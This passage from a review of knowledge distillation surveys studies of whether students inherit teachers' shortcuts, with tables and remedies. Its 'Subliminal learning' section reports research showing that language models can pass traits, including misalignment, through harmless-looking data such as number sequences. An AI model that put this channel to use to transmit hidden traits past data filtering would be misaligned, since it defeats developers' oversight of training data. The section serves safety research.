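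Differences in architecture limited how much students inherited from their teachers. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had a shape bias of 0.615, but its ResNet-18 student stayed at 0.20. Adversarial images made for the transformer fooled the distilled and undistilled students at the same rate, about 22%. Distillation from a transformer also hardly changed the student's sensitivity to colour. A student may not pick up its teacher's habit if the student's architecture makes a different kind of solution easier to learn.

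### The geometric explanation

Ojha and colleagues explain these results by the teacher's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. From a label, the student can learn only which side of the boundary an example is on, but the teacher's probability also indicates how far away the boundary is. The student's boundary therefore has to touch a circle around each example with that distance as its radius, and far fewer boundaries do this than separate the classes. For a linear classifier with m input features, m + 1 suitably independent examples leave only one solution, the teacher's own weights. This is the same condition as in the two-feature example, and it also fails when two features always vary together.

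To test the idea in nonlinear networks, the researchers trained a teacher on three versions of MNIST: the original grey digits, digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. They then distilled it into a student of the same architecture using only the grey digits. On coloured backgrounds, a student trained on grey digits without a teacher scored 72.9%, one trained to match the teacher's outputs scored 91.8%, and one trained to match its middle layer scored 97.1%. On photograph patches, the same three students scored 56.1%, 67.9% and 64.1%.

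They then compared decision boundaries by choosing three images at random, classifying points on the plane through them, and measuring how much two networks' decision regions overlapped. On grey digits, the student trained alone had an overlap of 0.91 with the teacher, and output distillation raised this to 0.93. On coloured digits, distillation raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.67. An ordinary test can understate inheritance because two students that hardly differ on familiar images may differ greatly on unfamiliar ones.

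The linear argument does not fully explain this result. Grey digits do not vary in colour, so a linear student could not learn from them how its teacher weighs colour. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the teacher learned to recognise shape regardless of colour, and that the student picked this up from the grey digits. A student network could do that if it detects strokes in much the same way in grey and coloured images.

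In these experiments, however, the student's data contained no planted cue that was easier to learn than the teacher's solution. When Wu and colleagues added such a cue, students used it even if their teacher had never encountered it.

### Groups on which the teacher does badly

Ojha and colleagues also tested distillation from a biased teacher. The task was to classify faces by gender, using images from seven racial groups. The teacher, a small ResNet-20, trained on 4,000 images from each of six groups and none from the seventh. The student had the same architecture and trained on 3,850 different images, 2,000 of them from the seventh group. Without distillation, the student was about equally accurate for all groups. Distillation raised its overall accuracy, but raised it less for the seventh group, which made the student less fair.

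This is suggestive, but the experiment had no second teacher that was equally accurate overall and balanced across groups. The teacher may also have done badly simply because its training data had no faces from that group, which is a different fault from relying on a spurious feature.

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) studied the uneven benefits of distillation more systematically. Distilling a ResNet-34 into another ResNet-34 on ImageNet raised average accuracy by 0.4 points over training on labels alone, but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Accuracy on the worst classes fell in all six combinations of teacher and student size, by 0.4 to 3.8 points, with no clear relation to the size difference between teacher and student.

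On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the worst class's score by 3.3 points. After the researchers removed images until the rarest class had a hundredth as many as the most common one, distillation still raised the average score by 2.2 points but lowered the worst class's by 1.5. On CIFAR-10, reduced in the same way, distillation raised the worst class's score by 4.4 points, so rarity alone does not determine whether distillation harms a class.

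Lukasik and colleagues attribute the harm to confident mistakes by the teacher. They measured the teacher's margin, the probability it gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. On the reduced CIFAR-100, they sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. The teacher's average margin on test images was negative in five of these groups, and there the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. The harm grew when they used the student as the teacher for another round. Accuracy on the worst ten classes was 3.0% when training with labels alone, 0.9% after one round of distillation and 0% after two, while average accuracy hardly changed.

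Their remedy gives the student less of the teacher's output on classes where the teacher is unreliable. In place of the single weight α in the distillation loss, each class y has its own:

α_y = max(0, average over examples of class y of [p_y − mean of the other classes' probabilities])

Lukasik and colleagues estimate this average on labelled examples held out of training. If it is negative, the student learns that class from labels alone. In one run on the reduced CIFAR-100, class weights raised average accuracy from 45.4% with ordinary distillation to 48.6%, and accuracy on the worst ten classes from 0.9% to 4.2%. On the full CIFAR-100, shuffling the weights among the classes lowered accuracy on the worst ten from 56.6% to 53.1%. The benefit therefore depended on trusting the teacher for the right classes, which supports the explanation, although they did not try a different teacher. Class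 weights would not be enough for Waterbirds, where a teacher can be reliable for waterbirds as a whole and still fail on waterbirds in front of land.

The results of one of their experiments look more like reliance on a particular feature. A teacher made of 500 decision trees predicted from census records whether a person earned at least $50,000, and the student was a single tree. Distillation raised the student's balanced accuracy, which counts both income classes equally, from 76.2% to 79.3%. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points for men with high incomes and fell by 2.2 for men with low incomes. It rose for women in both income classes. The distilled tree therefore predicted high incomes for men more often, both correctly and incorrectly, as it would if it relied more on sex or on something correlated with it. A flip test that changed only the recorded sex would have shown whether the tree relied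 more on sex itself, but the researchers compared only accuracies. They also found that accuracy fell by 66.7 points for high-income American Indian women, but that group probably included only a handful of people.

In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2025) also found that distillation affects some classes more than others. At higher temperatures, students more consistently gave similar inputs similar predictions. Uneven accuracy is a recurring effect of distillation, but it doesn't show which feature a student uses.

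### A planted shortcut

Abbasi measured reliance directly in a September 2026 preprint. He tested ten hypotheses, all fixed before he computed results on the test data, which covered 35 weeks of real internet traffic. The results supported two hypotheses, were the opposite of what he predicted for three, and did not support the other five. Three of the ten concerned the planted feature, whose reliability in training is ρ.

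For the first of these, teacher and students all trained with the feature in their inputs. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the students 101,000. One student trained on labels alone, and the other learned from the teacher at a temperature of 4. The flip test gave these values for reliance, each the mean of three random seeds:

| Model | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
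| Teacher | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.800 |
| Student without teacher | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.945 |
| Distilled student | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.870 |

Abbasi had predicted that distillation would increase reliance at the two highest values of ρ. Averaged over those two values, reliance was instead 0.032 lower in the distilled student than in the student trained alone, because of the result at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.9 the distilled student relied on the feature 0.011 more, a small difference compared with the gap between either student and the teacher. Both students relied on the shortcut nearly twice as much as the teacher did, so the one trained alone did not need a teacher to learn it.

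At ρ = 1, the distilled student falls about halfway between the teacher and the student trained alone. The training data contain no conflict examples at this setting, but the teacher's scores may still vary with the packets of each record. A student can't reproduce that variation from the planted feature alone, so distillation may have trained it to use the packets as well. This would match the two-feature example in which the intended feature varied within a class.

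Abbasi concludes that a model's size determines its reliance on a visible shortcut. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that distillation made little difference, because the teacher and students differed in architecture and training time (10 and 20 passes over the data) as well as size, and the shortcut experiment used only one size of student. Abbasi limits the claim to these two sizes and doesn't infer that reliance changes smoothly with capacity.

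The experiment also never paired a clean teacher with a student that could use the feature, which is the comparison needed to isolate inheritance of a visible shortcut. At each value of ρ, the feature was equally reliable in the teacher's and student's training data, so the table can't show how much the distilled student's reliance on it would have changed with a different teacher.

#### Over-confidence without the feature

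For the other two hypotheses, Abbasi did vary the teacher. He removed the feature from the students' inputs and distilled students of the same architecture from teachers trained at ρ = 0.9 or 1 and from teachers trained at ρ = 0. Any difference between the students had to come through the soft targets.

The students of shortcut-reliant teachers were more overconfident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.0086 higher, or a little under one percentage point. The p-value was 0.005 after correcting for the ten tests. This is likely because a teacher with a dependable extra cue makes near-certain predictions even for records whose packets are ambiguous, and its student learns to match that confidence without having the cue.

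The student's macro-F1 did not change. It became slightly better at distinguishing between traffic from known services and traffic from services absent from training, although Abbasi had predicted it would get worse. A shortcut in the teacher can therefore affect a student that cannot use it, and the effect need not be a loss of accuracy.

#### How specific the inheritance is

The main experiment instead tested which records a student scores as familiar, using an ensemble and a wide network as the two teachers. Teacher-specific effects were small at a temperature of 4 and absent at a temperature of 1. Because the two teachers were different kinds of model, Abbasi later repeated the comparison at a temperature of 4 with two members of the ensemble that differed only in their random seed. Each student shifted towards its own teacher, by 0.022 and 0.019 in correlation. A student trained only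 on the ensemble's top answers showed no shift, so the pattern had come through the soft targets.

For scale, Abbasi measured how much an undistilled student happens to favour one ensemble member over another. The median difference was 0.006 and the 95th percentile was 0.016. The ensemble's effect of 0.007 is therefore hard to distinguish from this background variation, but the wide network's effect of 0.026 and the two later effects exceed it.

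Abbasi goes further and says that the student inherited its teacher's weakness at detecting unknown services that resemble known ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the student scored 0.846 when trained alone and 0.788 when trained by the ensemble, which itself scored 0.805. But label smoothing, which needs no teacher, lowered the same student's score to 0.795, so softer targets alone may account for most of the decline.

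This single-author study has stronger controls than most work on this question, but its shortcut results come from three seeds, small networks and an artificial feature in one dataset. The six comparisons behind the over-confidence result use each seed's clean teacher twice, so they are not fully independent. Abbasi also ran all the shortcut tests on a week of traffic that had already guided his choice of training settings, but tested the other seven hypotheses on untouched weeks. The over-confidence finding needs to be replicated with larger models and natural shortcuts before anyone can assume it is general.

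### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a language model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same procedure could transmit misalignment, harmful tendencies the developers did not intend, through data that looked harmless. It worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model, such as when both were versions of GPT-4.1. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in April 2026.

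The researchers also proved a theorem about why this can happen. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, or nearly the same, and it covers a single small step of gradient descent. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights after a step that strengthens the trait, and let J be the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

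Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Because Δ points towards the trait, the student's step either moves it towards the trait or leaves the trait unchanged. The input can be anything, including numbers or random noise, as long as the teacher's change affects its output on that input. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its table of derivatives is different, so the expression is no longer a squared length and can be negative.

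#### Testing the theorem over many steps

The theorem does not guarantee that the overlap stays positive after the first training step, and training takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether it does on a small digit network that Cloud and colleagues devised. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

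The student trained on no digits, and its loss did not involve the digit outputs, yet it classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% by chance. Its final-layer weights for the digit outputs received no gradient, so all of this ability came from changes in the hidden layers that the two sets of outputs share.

Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each distillation step with the direction that would have improved digit classification. The overlap was positive in 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). When they removed this component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. The small overlap therefore caused nearly all the unintended learning in this network.

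They also tested liminal training, a proposed defence that keeps the student close to its starting behaviour early on, then gradually loosens that constraint. Accuracy fell only to 49.0%, because the student acquired the trait later. Removing the overlap works much better, but it requires knowing what the trait is and having data that measure it.

#### When it occurs in language models

Recent results differ on when a teacher's trait passes to its student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports experiments on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The trait passed to the student with low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices in place of all the weights, but not when the researchers trained every weight. Transfer also required an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly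 low loss on the teacher's data without passing on the trait.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer in both cases where the other study found none, although with plain gradient descent this took an extensive search for suitable training settings. Its teacher got the trait from a fixed vector added to its internal activations, which may produce a stronger signal in the data than other methods do. This difference could explain the disagreement, so it's too early to say that training all the weights prevents subliminal learning.

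The traits studied have also been simple, such as a favourite animal or tree. In its summary of the published paper, Nature Asia calls these examples simplistic and says the mechanism in language models needs further study.

#### How this differs from learning a visible feature

A student can learn a visible spurious feature from any teacher, or without one, because the feature is in its inputs and predicts the targets. The student doesn't need to share the teacher's initial weights or architecture. Conflict examples can reveal the reliance, and adding suitable ones to the distillation data can reduce it. In subliminal learning, by contrast, shared starting weights make the transfer possible even when the relevant feature is absent from the data. A student can pick up a teacher's preference for owls, for example, even after every mention of owls has been deleted.

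The theorem gives no reason to expect subliminal transfer in ordinary distillation, where a small network with its own random starting weights learns from a large one. It is relevant when teacher and student derive from the same model, as they often do when developers train a language model on another version's output. In principle the theorem covers reliance on a spurious feature like any other trait, but the experiments here measured preferences, misalignment and digit classification, so whether a shortcut would transfer this way is still untested.

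### Which kinds of reliance come from the teacher

The best evidence of inheritance is for sensitivity to colour, particular adversarial weaknesses and over-confidence, because each changed when researchers swapped the teacher or, for adversarial images, the network under attack. The evidence on colour and adversarial weaknesses comes from image networks with related architectures. The evidence on over-confidence comes from Abbasi's small traffic classifiers, and only in that case did the teacher start with a shortcut.

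A model can learn to rely on a visible, easily extracted feature without a teacher. In Abbasi's experiment, distillation from a teacher equally exposed to the feature changed this reliance little unless the feature was perfectly reliable. No experiment here gave students access to the spurious feature and then compared a clean teacher with a shortcut-reliant one, so these results don't rule out harm from a shortcut-reliant teacher. The teacher's mistakes are a plausible cause of distilled students' poor performance on some groups, but without that comparison their effect is hard to separate from those of scarce data and the student's limits.

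## Does a teacher that resists shortcuts produce a student that resists them?

A student distilled from a clean teacher usually relies on the shortcut less than the same network trained on labels alone, but more than the teacher does. Some researchers have therefore extended output distillation, for instance by giving more weight to examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label, or by matching the networks' inner layers.

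### Distilling debiased models

Cheng and colleagues ran the widest set of experiments, on two image datasets and two text datasets. The image datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA, which consists of celebrity photographs. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. In the text dataset MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Models trained on either text dataset tend to rely on word overlap, so the researchers also tested them on specially written hard examples. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge" share every word, but neither follows from the other.

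The text experiments used BERT and T5, and the image experiments used ResNets and vision transformers, each in five sizes. The BERT models ranged from 2 to 24 layers. The experiments compared standard training with eight debiasing methods, some for text and others for images. Several of the text methods use a product of experts, which combines the main model's predictions during training with those of a deliberately biased model, such as one that reads only the second sentence of each MNLI pair. The main model gains little from examples that the biased model already gets right, so it learns mostly from the others. One of the image methods retrains only the network's last layer, on data in which all groups are equally common.

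The researchers then distilled larger models into smaller ones. Each student kept its debiasing loss and also learned to match its teacher.

Students did worse than their larger teachers on both ordinary and changed tests. For several debiasing methods on text, teachers scored 0 to 5 points higher than their students on the hard examples at every combination of sizes. Students of the largest teachers also agreed with their teachers less often on the changed tests than on the ordinary ones. The differences were smallest when teacher and student were close in size.

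A bigger teacher did not reliably help. When a tiny student learned from a base-sized teacher instead of a smaller, medium-sized one, its spurious gap grew from 6.5 to 8.1 points. These figures come from standard training, so they don't show how a larger debiased teacher would affect the student. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a tiny student lacks the capacity to follow a much larger teacher.

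The students' shortfall may partly reflect their smaller size, which Abbasi blamed for his student models' reliance on a shortcut. On text, distilled students had higher ordinary accuracy than same-size students trained without a teacher, but their accuracy on the hard examples generally differed by no more than a point. The spurious gap therefore widened mainly because ordinary accuracy rose.

Distillation looked more harmful on images. For most combinations of teacher and student size, distilled students had lower worst-group accuracy than students trained without a teacher. The largest gap was 7.5 points, for a tiny student with the second-largest teacher. The tiny student lost only 1.9 points with the largest teacher, so the harm did not steadily increase with teacher size.

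Cheng and colleagues conclude that training a debiased model does not benefit from a teacher. They suspect that distillation makes students overconfident and that imperfectly debiased teachers pass on some of their bias. They can't confirm the second idea from their experiments, because they did not compare students of a debiased teacher with students of an equally accurate ordinary one. Both the distilled and the undistilled students were also trained with a debiasing loss, so the comparison tests whether a teacher adds anything to that loss. A student trained without the loss might benefit more from a teacher.

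#### Looking inside the models

To find where the student and teacher diverge, the researchers compared their activations using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same examples. On ordinary data, the student's early and later layers resembled the teacher's corresponding layers. On the changed data, the middle and later layers matched less well. One would expect this if the student had learned to reproduce the teacher's answers partly by other means, but the measure doesn't identify the feature responsible.

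Cheng and colleagues also estimated how much each component of a model raised or lowered the output logit. Attention heads, which move information between words, had a moderately positive effect in teachers but a negative effect in students, whether or not the students were distilled. The reversal could come from the difference in size, although the researchers attribute it to distillation. Distilled students relied more than undistilled ones on the layers that process each word separately. The researchers suggest that matching logits may not capture what the earlier layers contribute.

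#### Three remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways of bringing students closer to their teachers. They trained both teacher and student on better data, using filtered text with weaker spurious correlations and image sets with balanced groups. They distilled in small steps, with each student teaching the next size down. They also initialized the student with the teacher's weights, or with those of its first few layers if the student was smaller.

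| Method | Teacher's lead on ordinary test | Teacher's lead on changed test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Distillation in steps | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

Better data helped most, but it also changed what the teacher learned, so the gain is not a gain from distillation alone.

The researchers report that the three remedies brought the student's spurious gap closer to the teacher's by 4.5, 2.8 and 1.2 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the leads in the table. Subtracting the leads for plain distillation should give a difference in spurious gap of 7.3 − 5.1 = 2.2 points, but the researchers report 12.7. The same subtraction gives a larger difference for better data, 3.1 points, even though better data improved the student relative to its teacher on both tests. The two leads are therefore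 safer evidence than the reported change in the gap.

### A clean teacher as the only protection

In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) tested students trained without a debiasing loss. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 for images, and BERT into the smaller DistilBERT for text. The ResNet-50 had been trained to minimise the loss on its worst-performing group, the method Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI, they used CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups.

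The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last two distillation methods, DeTT and DeDieR, also give some examples more weight.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.4 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Student, labels alone | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, worst-group training without teacher | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |
| Student, distillation with labels | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
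| Student, distillation without labels | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Student, DeTT | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
| Student, DeDieR | 89.8 | 89.6 | 78.3 | 78.9 |

On Waterbirds, plain output distillation from a clean teacher raised the student's worst-group accuracy by 51 points over training on labels alone. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but their undistilled students were trained with debiasing losses, so the closer comparison is with the student that had worst-group training and no teacher. Compared with that student, distillation without labels scored 3.8 points higher on Waterbirds and 3.5 higher on MNLI, but 2.0 lower on CelebA and 3.3 lower on CivilComments. The two studies are compatible if a clean teacher can replace debiasing in the student but adds little when the student is already debiased.

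Giving the label term the same weight as the teacher term lowered worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds and 22 points on CelebA, compared with learning from the teacher alone. The labels are correct even for conflict examples, so they don't teach the shortcut directly. But hard labels lack the graded scores that forced the student to use the intended feature in the two-feature example. With hard labels, a student can learn most images from their backgrounds and memorise the few exceptions.

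Tiwari and colleagues did not distil from an ordinary teacher in the same way, so part of the gain could come from soft targets in general. However, 51 points would be a surprisingly large gain from soft targets alone.

#### DeDieR and DeTT

Tiwari and colleagues' method, DeDieR, gives more weight to likely conflict examples without needing group labels. It relies on networks' tendency to compute simple features in their early layers. The researchers attach a small extra classifier to an early layer of the student and train it to predict the label. If the background is easy to extract, this classifier will confidently label a waterbird on land as a landbird. After one pass over Waterbirds, early-layer classifiers got nearly all the conflict examples wrong. Only about 10–20% of their mistakes were on conflict examples, but the classifiers were more confident in those mistakes than in the others.

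The method measures confidence by the margin m, the highest class probability minus the second highest. Each example's distillation loss then gets the weight

w = 1 if the early classifier is right

w = exp(β · m^α) if it is wrong

The constants α and β set how steeply the weight rises with confidence and how large it can become. During training, the researchers update the early classifier and all the weights after every pass over the data. The student trains only on the weighted distillation loss, without the label term.

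For Waterbirds, they chose α = 0.05 and β = 4, which gives a weight of about 35 to a mistake with a margin of 0.1 and about 55 to a completely confident one. Whether the early classifier is wrong therefore matters much more than how confident it is. On MNLI, where α = 0.2 and β = 3, the same two mistakes get weights of about 7 and 20. On Waterbirds, the method gave the most weight to the right images. The two conflict groups, with 56 and 184 training images, had average weights of 49 and 39, compared with 3 and 11 for the other two groups.

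DeTT, the closest earlier method, trains the student to match the teacher's last-layer activations and then attaches the teacher's final classification layer to the student. It also gives more weight to examples that a separate, briefly trained network got wrong, and this set of examples stays fixed throughout training.

DeDieR had higher worst-group accuracy than DeTT on all four datasets, but its 0.1-point lead on CelebA was well within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, it led by 2.3 points. The DeDieR student was least accurate there on landbirds on land, where the background matches the bird, so its remaining errors were not concentrated on images where the two conflict.

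Distillation without labels uses the same teacher as DeDieR but no weights, so comparing the two shows the effect of the weights. The weights raised worst-group accuracy by 4.9 points on Waterbirds and by 27.9 points on MNLI. The MNLI gain is harder to interpret because average accuracy also rose, from 57.3% to 80.1%. The unweighted student had evidently learned the task poorly, and the weights may have improved its training in general.

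DeDieR needs only the teacher's outputs, and no group labels for the student's training data. But the teacher's training used group labels, and the researchers used a validation set with group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop. The distillation data must also contain conflict examples. If every waterbird were on water, the early classifier could be right by using the background, and its mistakes would no longer reveal the shortcut. The method also depends on the teacher being right about the conflict examples. If the teacher relied on the shortcut, the weights would make the student copy the teacher most closely where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

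### When every training example fits the shortcut

*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* tests this harder case with teachers that ignore the spurious feature. The teachers were networks trained on ImageNet, and the students had to learn only five of its classes, all wading birds. The researchers placed a handwritten digit in the corner of 0%, 50% or 100% of the distillation images, with a fixed digit for each bird (0 for spoonbills, 1 for flamingos and so on). The digits in the test images were random. The teachers scored at least 97% even when every test image had a digit.

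The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent when 0, 50 and 100% of images have digits. Chance accuracy is 20%.

| Teacher and student | Output distillation | Best of three other inner-layer methods | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8, 83.9, 45.6 | 92.3, 91.6, 61.6 | 93.6, 91.7, 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNet-v4 | 90.0, 62.7, 32.0 | 91.3, 75.1, 30.7 | 96.8, 92.7, 66.9 |
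| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormer-v2 | 91.9, 72.7, 24.0 | 95.7, 76.8, 28.5 | 96.4, 92.1, 58.3 |

When every image had digits on it, output distillation produced students that performed close to chance for two of the three pairs, although the teachers barely responded to the digits. These students must have learned the shortcut from the distillation data, as the linear student did when s always equalled 3x.

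Of the three other inner-layer methods, one compares the regions where activations are strong, another maximises the information that the student's activations carry about the teacher's, and the third uses a restricted linear map to align the student's activations with the teacher's. These methods also fell to around 30% or lower for the two larger teachers. Matching inner layers alone is therefore not enough to prevent the student from learning the digit.

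SubDistill matches only the part of the teacher's activations that matters for the five birds. At each of four layers, it first measures how sensitive the teacher's outputs for those birds are to each activation. From this it finds a small set of directions, U, that contribute most to the answer. It then trains the student to match the teacher along these directions by minimising

‖V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖² / ‖Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖²

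Here a_S and a_T are the student's and teacher's activations, and μ_S and μ_T are their averages. The student learns the matrix V, which is constrained to be orthogonal, so V can rotate the student's activations to line up with the teacher's but can't amplify a weak signal.

The researchers attribute SubDistill's results to this closer alignment. That is plausible because activations vary among images of the same bird in ways that a digit's identity can't predict, so a student has to use features of the bird to reproduce the variation. Discarding irrelevant directions may also help a small student because it has less to copy. The experiments don't separate the effect of the choice of directions from that of the constraint on V, so either could account for SubDistill's advantage over the other methods.

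The researchers also replaced parts of the test images and measured how much each change lowered the output. They swapped the corner digit for another and covered the other patches with a uniform colour. When trained with digits on every image, the smaller ResNet-18 depended mostly on the corner after output distillation, but more on the bird after SubDistill. The SubDistill student was the only one in this comparison whose patch scores correlated positively with the teacher's.

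Even so, SubDistill lost 30 and 38 points with the two larger teachers as the share of images with digits rose from 0 to 100%. The researchers also used validation images with random digits to choose the weight of the inner-layer loss and when to stop training. Such images would often be unavailable, because making them requires already knowing about the shortcut. The method also needs access to the teacher's activations and gradients, though the distillation data need no group labels. All methods had the same teacher, so the differences in results reflect how each method used it. But the study didn't train a student on labels alone or swap in a different teacher, so it can't show how much of the protection came from what the teacher had learned.

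### Matching the predictions of inner layers

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) did include such controls in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut, usually 20% of the data, and a student on the remaining images with the shortcut added. Teacher and student were usually both ResNet-18s, so the aim was to improve the student rather than make it smaller.

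In one experiment, researchers attached a small classifier, called a probe, to each of several inner layers of a network trained on chest X-rays. Faint noise that correlated with the disease label made the probes overconfident from the earliest layers, while a small square did so only in later layers. Training that constrains only the final output might therefore act too late in the network.

Their method compares the two networks' probes. The researchers train the teacher, freeze it and then train its probes to predict the diagnosis. After each pass that updates the student, they freeze the student in turn and retrain its probes. The student's loss is

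L = CE(y, q) + Σᵢ KL(student's probe i ‖ teacher's probe i)

The sum also includes the networks' final outputs. The layers don't have to be the same size, because the method compares predictions rather than activations.

#### Results on X-rays and skin lesions

The tasks were to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. The researchers planted a shortcut in the images, which was either noise, a square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. In the main comparison, the shortcut matched the label on every image the student trained on, but it was equally common in both classes in the test.

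The table lists two measures for chest X-rays. The first is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. The second is the sensitivity gap, which is how much the share of diseased cases detected differs between images where the shortcut agrees with the label and images where it conflicts.

| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
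|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.49, 1.00 | 0.53, 1.00 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Clean teacher, final output only | 0.61, 0.83 | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.68, 0.42 |
| Clean teacher, inner layers | 0.69, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.08 | 0.76, 0.03 |
| ImageNet teacher, inner layers | 0.63, 0.29 | 0.66, 0.24 | 0.68, 0.12 |
| No teacher, low confidence in inner layers | 0.64, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.11 | 0.67, 0.14 |
| Labels alone, data without shortcut | 0.71, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.02 |

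A sensitivity gap of 1.00 means the network found every diseased case with the shortcut and missed every one without it. Output distillation reduced reliance on the shortcut, and matching inner layers reduced it much further. On skin lesions, matching inner layers raised the AUC from 0.52–0.61 to 0.78–0.81, depending on the shortcut, and cut the sensitivity gap from at least 0.78 to at most 0.07. On X-rays from a different institution, which had no planted shortcut, the students' AUC was 0.73–0.76, compared with 0.74 for a network trained on clean data.

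The method also worked when a ResNet-18 taught a larger, deeper network, a DenseNet-121. The student's AUC on X-rays was between 0.63 and 0.70, compared with at most 0.53 for the same network trained on labels alone. In another test, on artificial brain scans, the shortcut was a subtle change of shape, and the validation data contained the same correlation as the training data. The method reduced the sensitivity gap there too, though not to the level of a network trained on clean scans.

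#### How much came from the teacher

Boland and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the teacher's medical knowledge mattered. One used a teacher trained only on ImageNet. The other used no teacher and trained the student's inner probes to give each class the same probability. For the fixed square on X-rays, the control without a teacher cut the sensitivity gap from 1.00 to 0.11, nearly as far as the clean teacher did. Much of the reduction therefore came from preventing the inner layers from becoming confident, which doesn't require a teacher.

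But a network can have a small sensitivity gap because it misses diseased cases equally often with and without the shortcut. The AUC gives better evidence of what the clean teacher contributed. On X-rays, it was 0.05 to 0.08 higher with the clean teacher than with the better control, and on skin lesions it was 0.02 to 0.05 higher. Not all of these differences were statistically significant.

Boland and colleagues' comparison between matching inner layers and matching only final outputs also changed the relative weight of the labels. They gave every term in the loss a weight of 1, so the student that matched five inner layers and the final output had six teacher terms and one label term, while the output-only student had one of each. Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that reducing the influence of the labels can itself make a large difference. An output-only student with six times the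 weight on its teacher term would have shown how much of the advantage came from the inner layers.

The method needs clean images to train the teacher, but not many. With a teacher trained on only 56 skin-lesion images, the student still relied on the shortcut less than one trained on labels alone. A teacher trained on X-rays from another institution also worked, but it needed more images to be as effective. Most tests also used validation data in which the shortcut was balanced across classes. The undistilled network trained on the full shortcut data had no clean images, so part of the method's advantage over it may come from the information in those images. Adding them to the student's training data might also have helped.

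#### A shortcut in the teacher's data

Boland and colleagues then added the shortcut to 5%, 10% or 15% of the diseased X-rays in the teacher's training data, and to none of the healthy ones. They kept its prevalence in the student's data at 85%. This experiment comes close to the comparison missing from the studies of shortcut-reliant teachers, because the students could use the shortcut and only their teachers' exposure to it varied.

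When the shortcut was a randomly placed square, the student performed about as well as a network trained on clean data, even with the square in 15% of the teacher's diseased images. When the shortcut was noise or a square in a fixed place, the student became noticeably worse at 5%. The researchers attribute this difference to the teacher needing fewer examples to learn noise or a fixed square.

A small amount of an easy shortcut in the teacher's data can therefore make the student worse. This is evidence that the teacher matters even when the student can learn the same shortcut from its own data. The evidence comes from one dataset and from artificial shortcuts, and a flip test on each teacher would have shown more directly whether the students' reliance followed their teachers'. Boland and colleagues advise removing the most conspicuous cues first, such as hospital logos and treatment devices,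 when they can't all be removed.

### Moving away from an early version of the teacher

*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (Raza, Tariq and Son, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither clean data nor group labels. The method assumes that a network relies on textures, colours and backgrounds early in training and later replaces many of these cues with better ones. A copy of the teacher saved early in training should therefore show what the student ought to avoid. The method uses the copy saved 15% of the way through the teacher's training.

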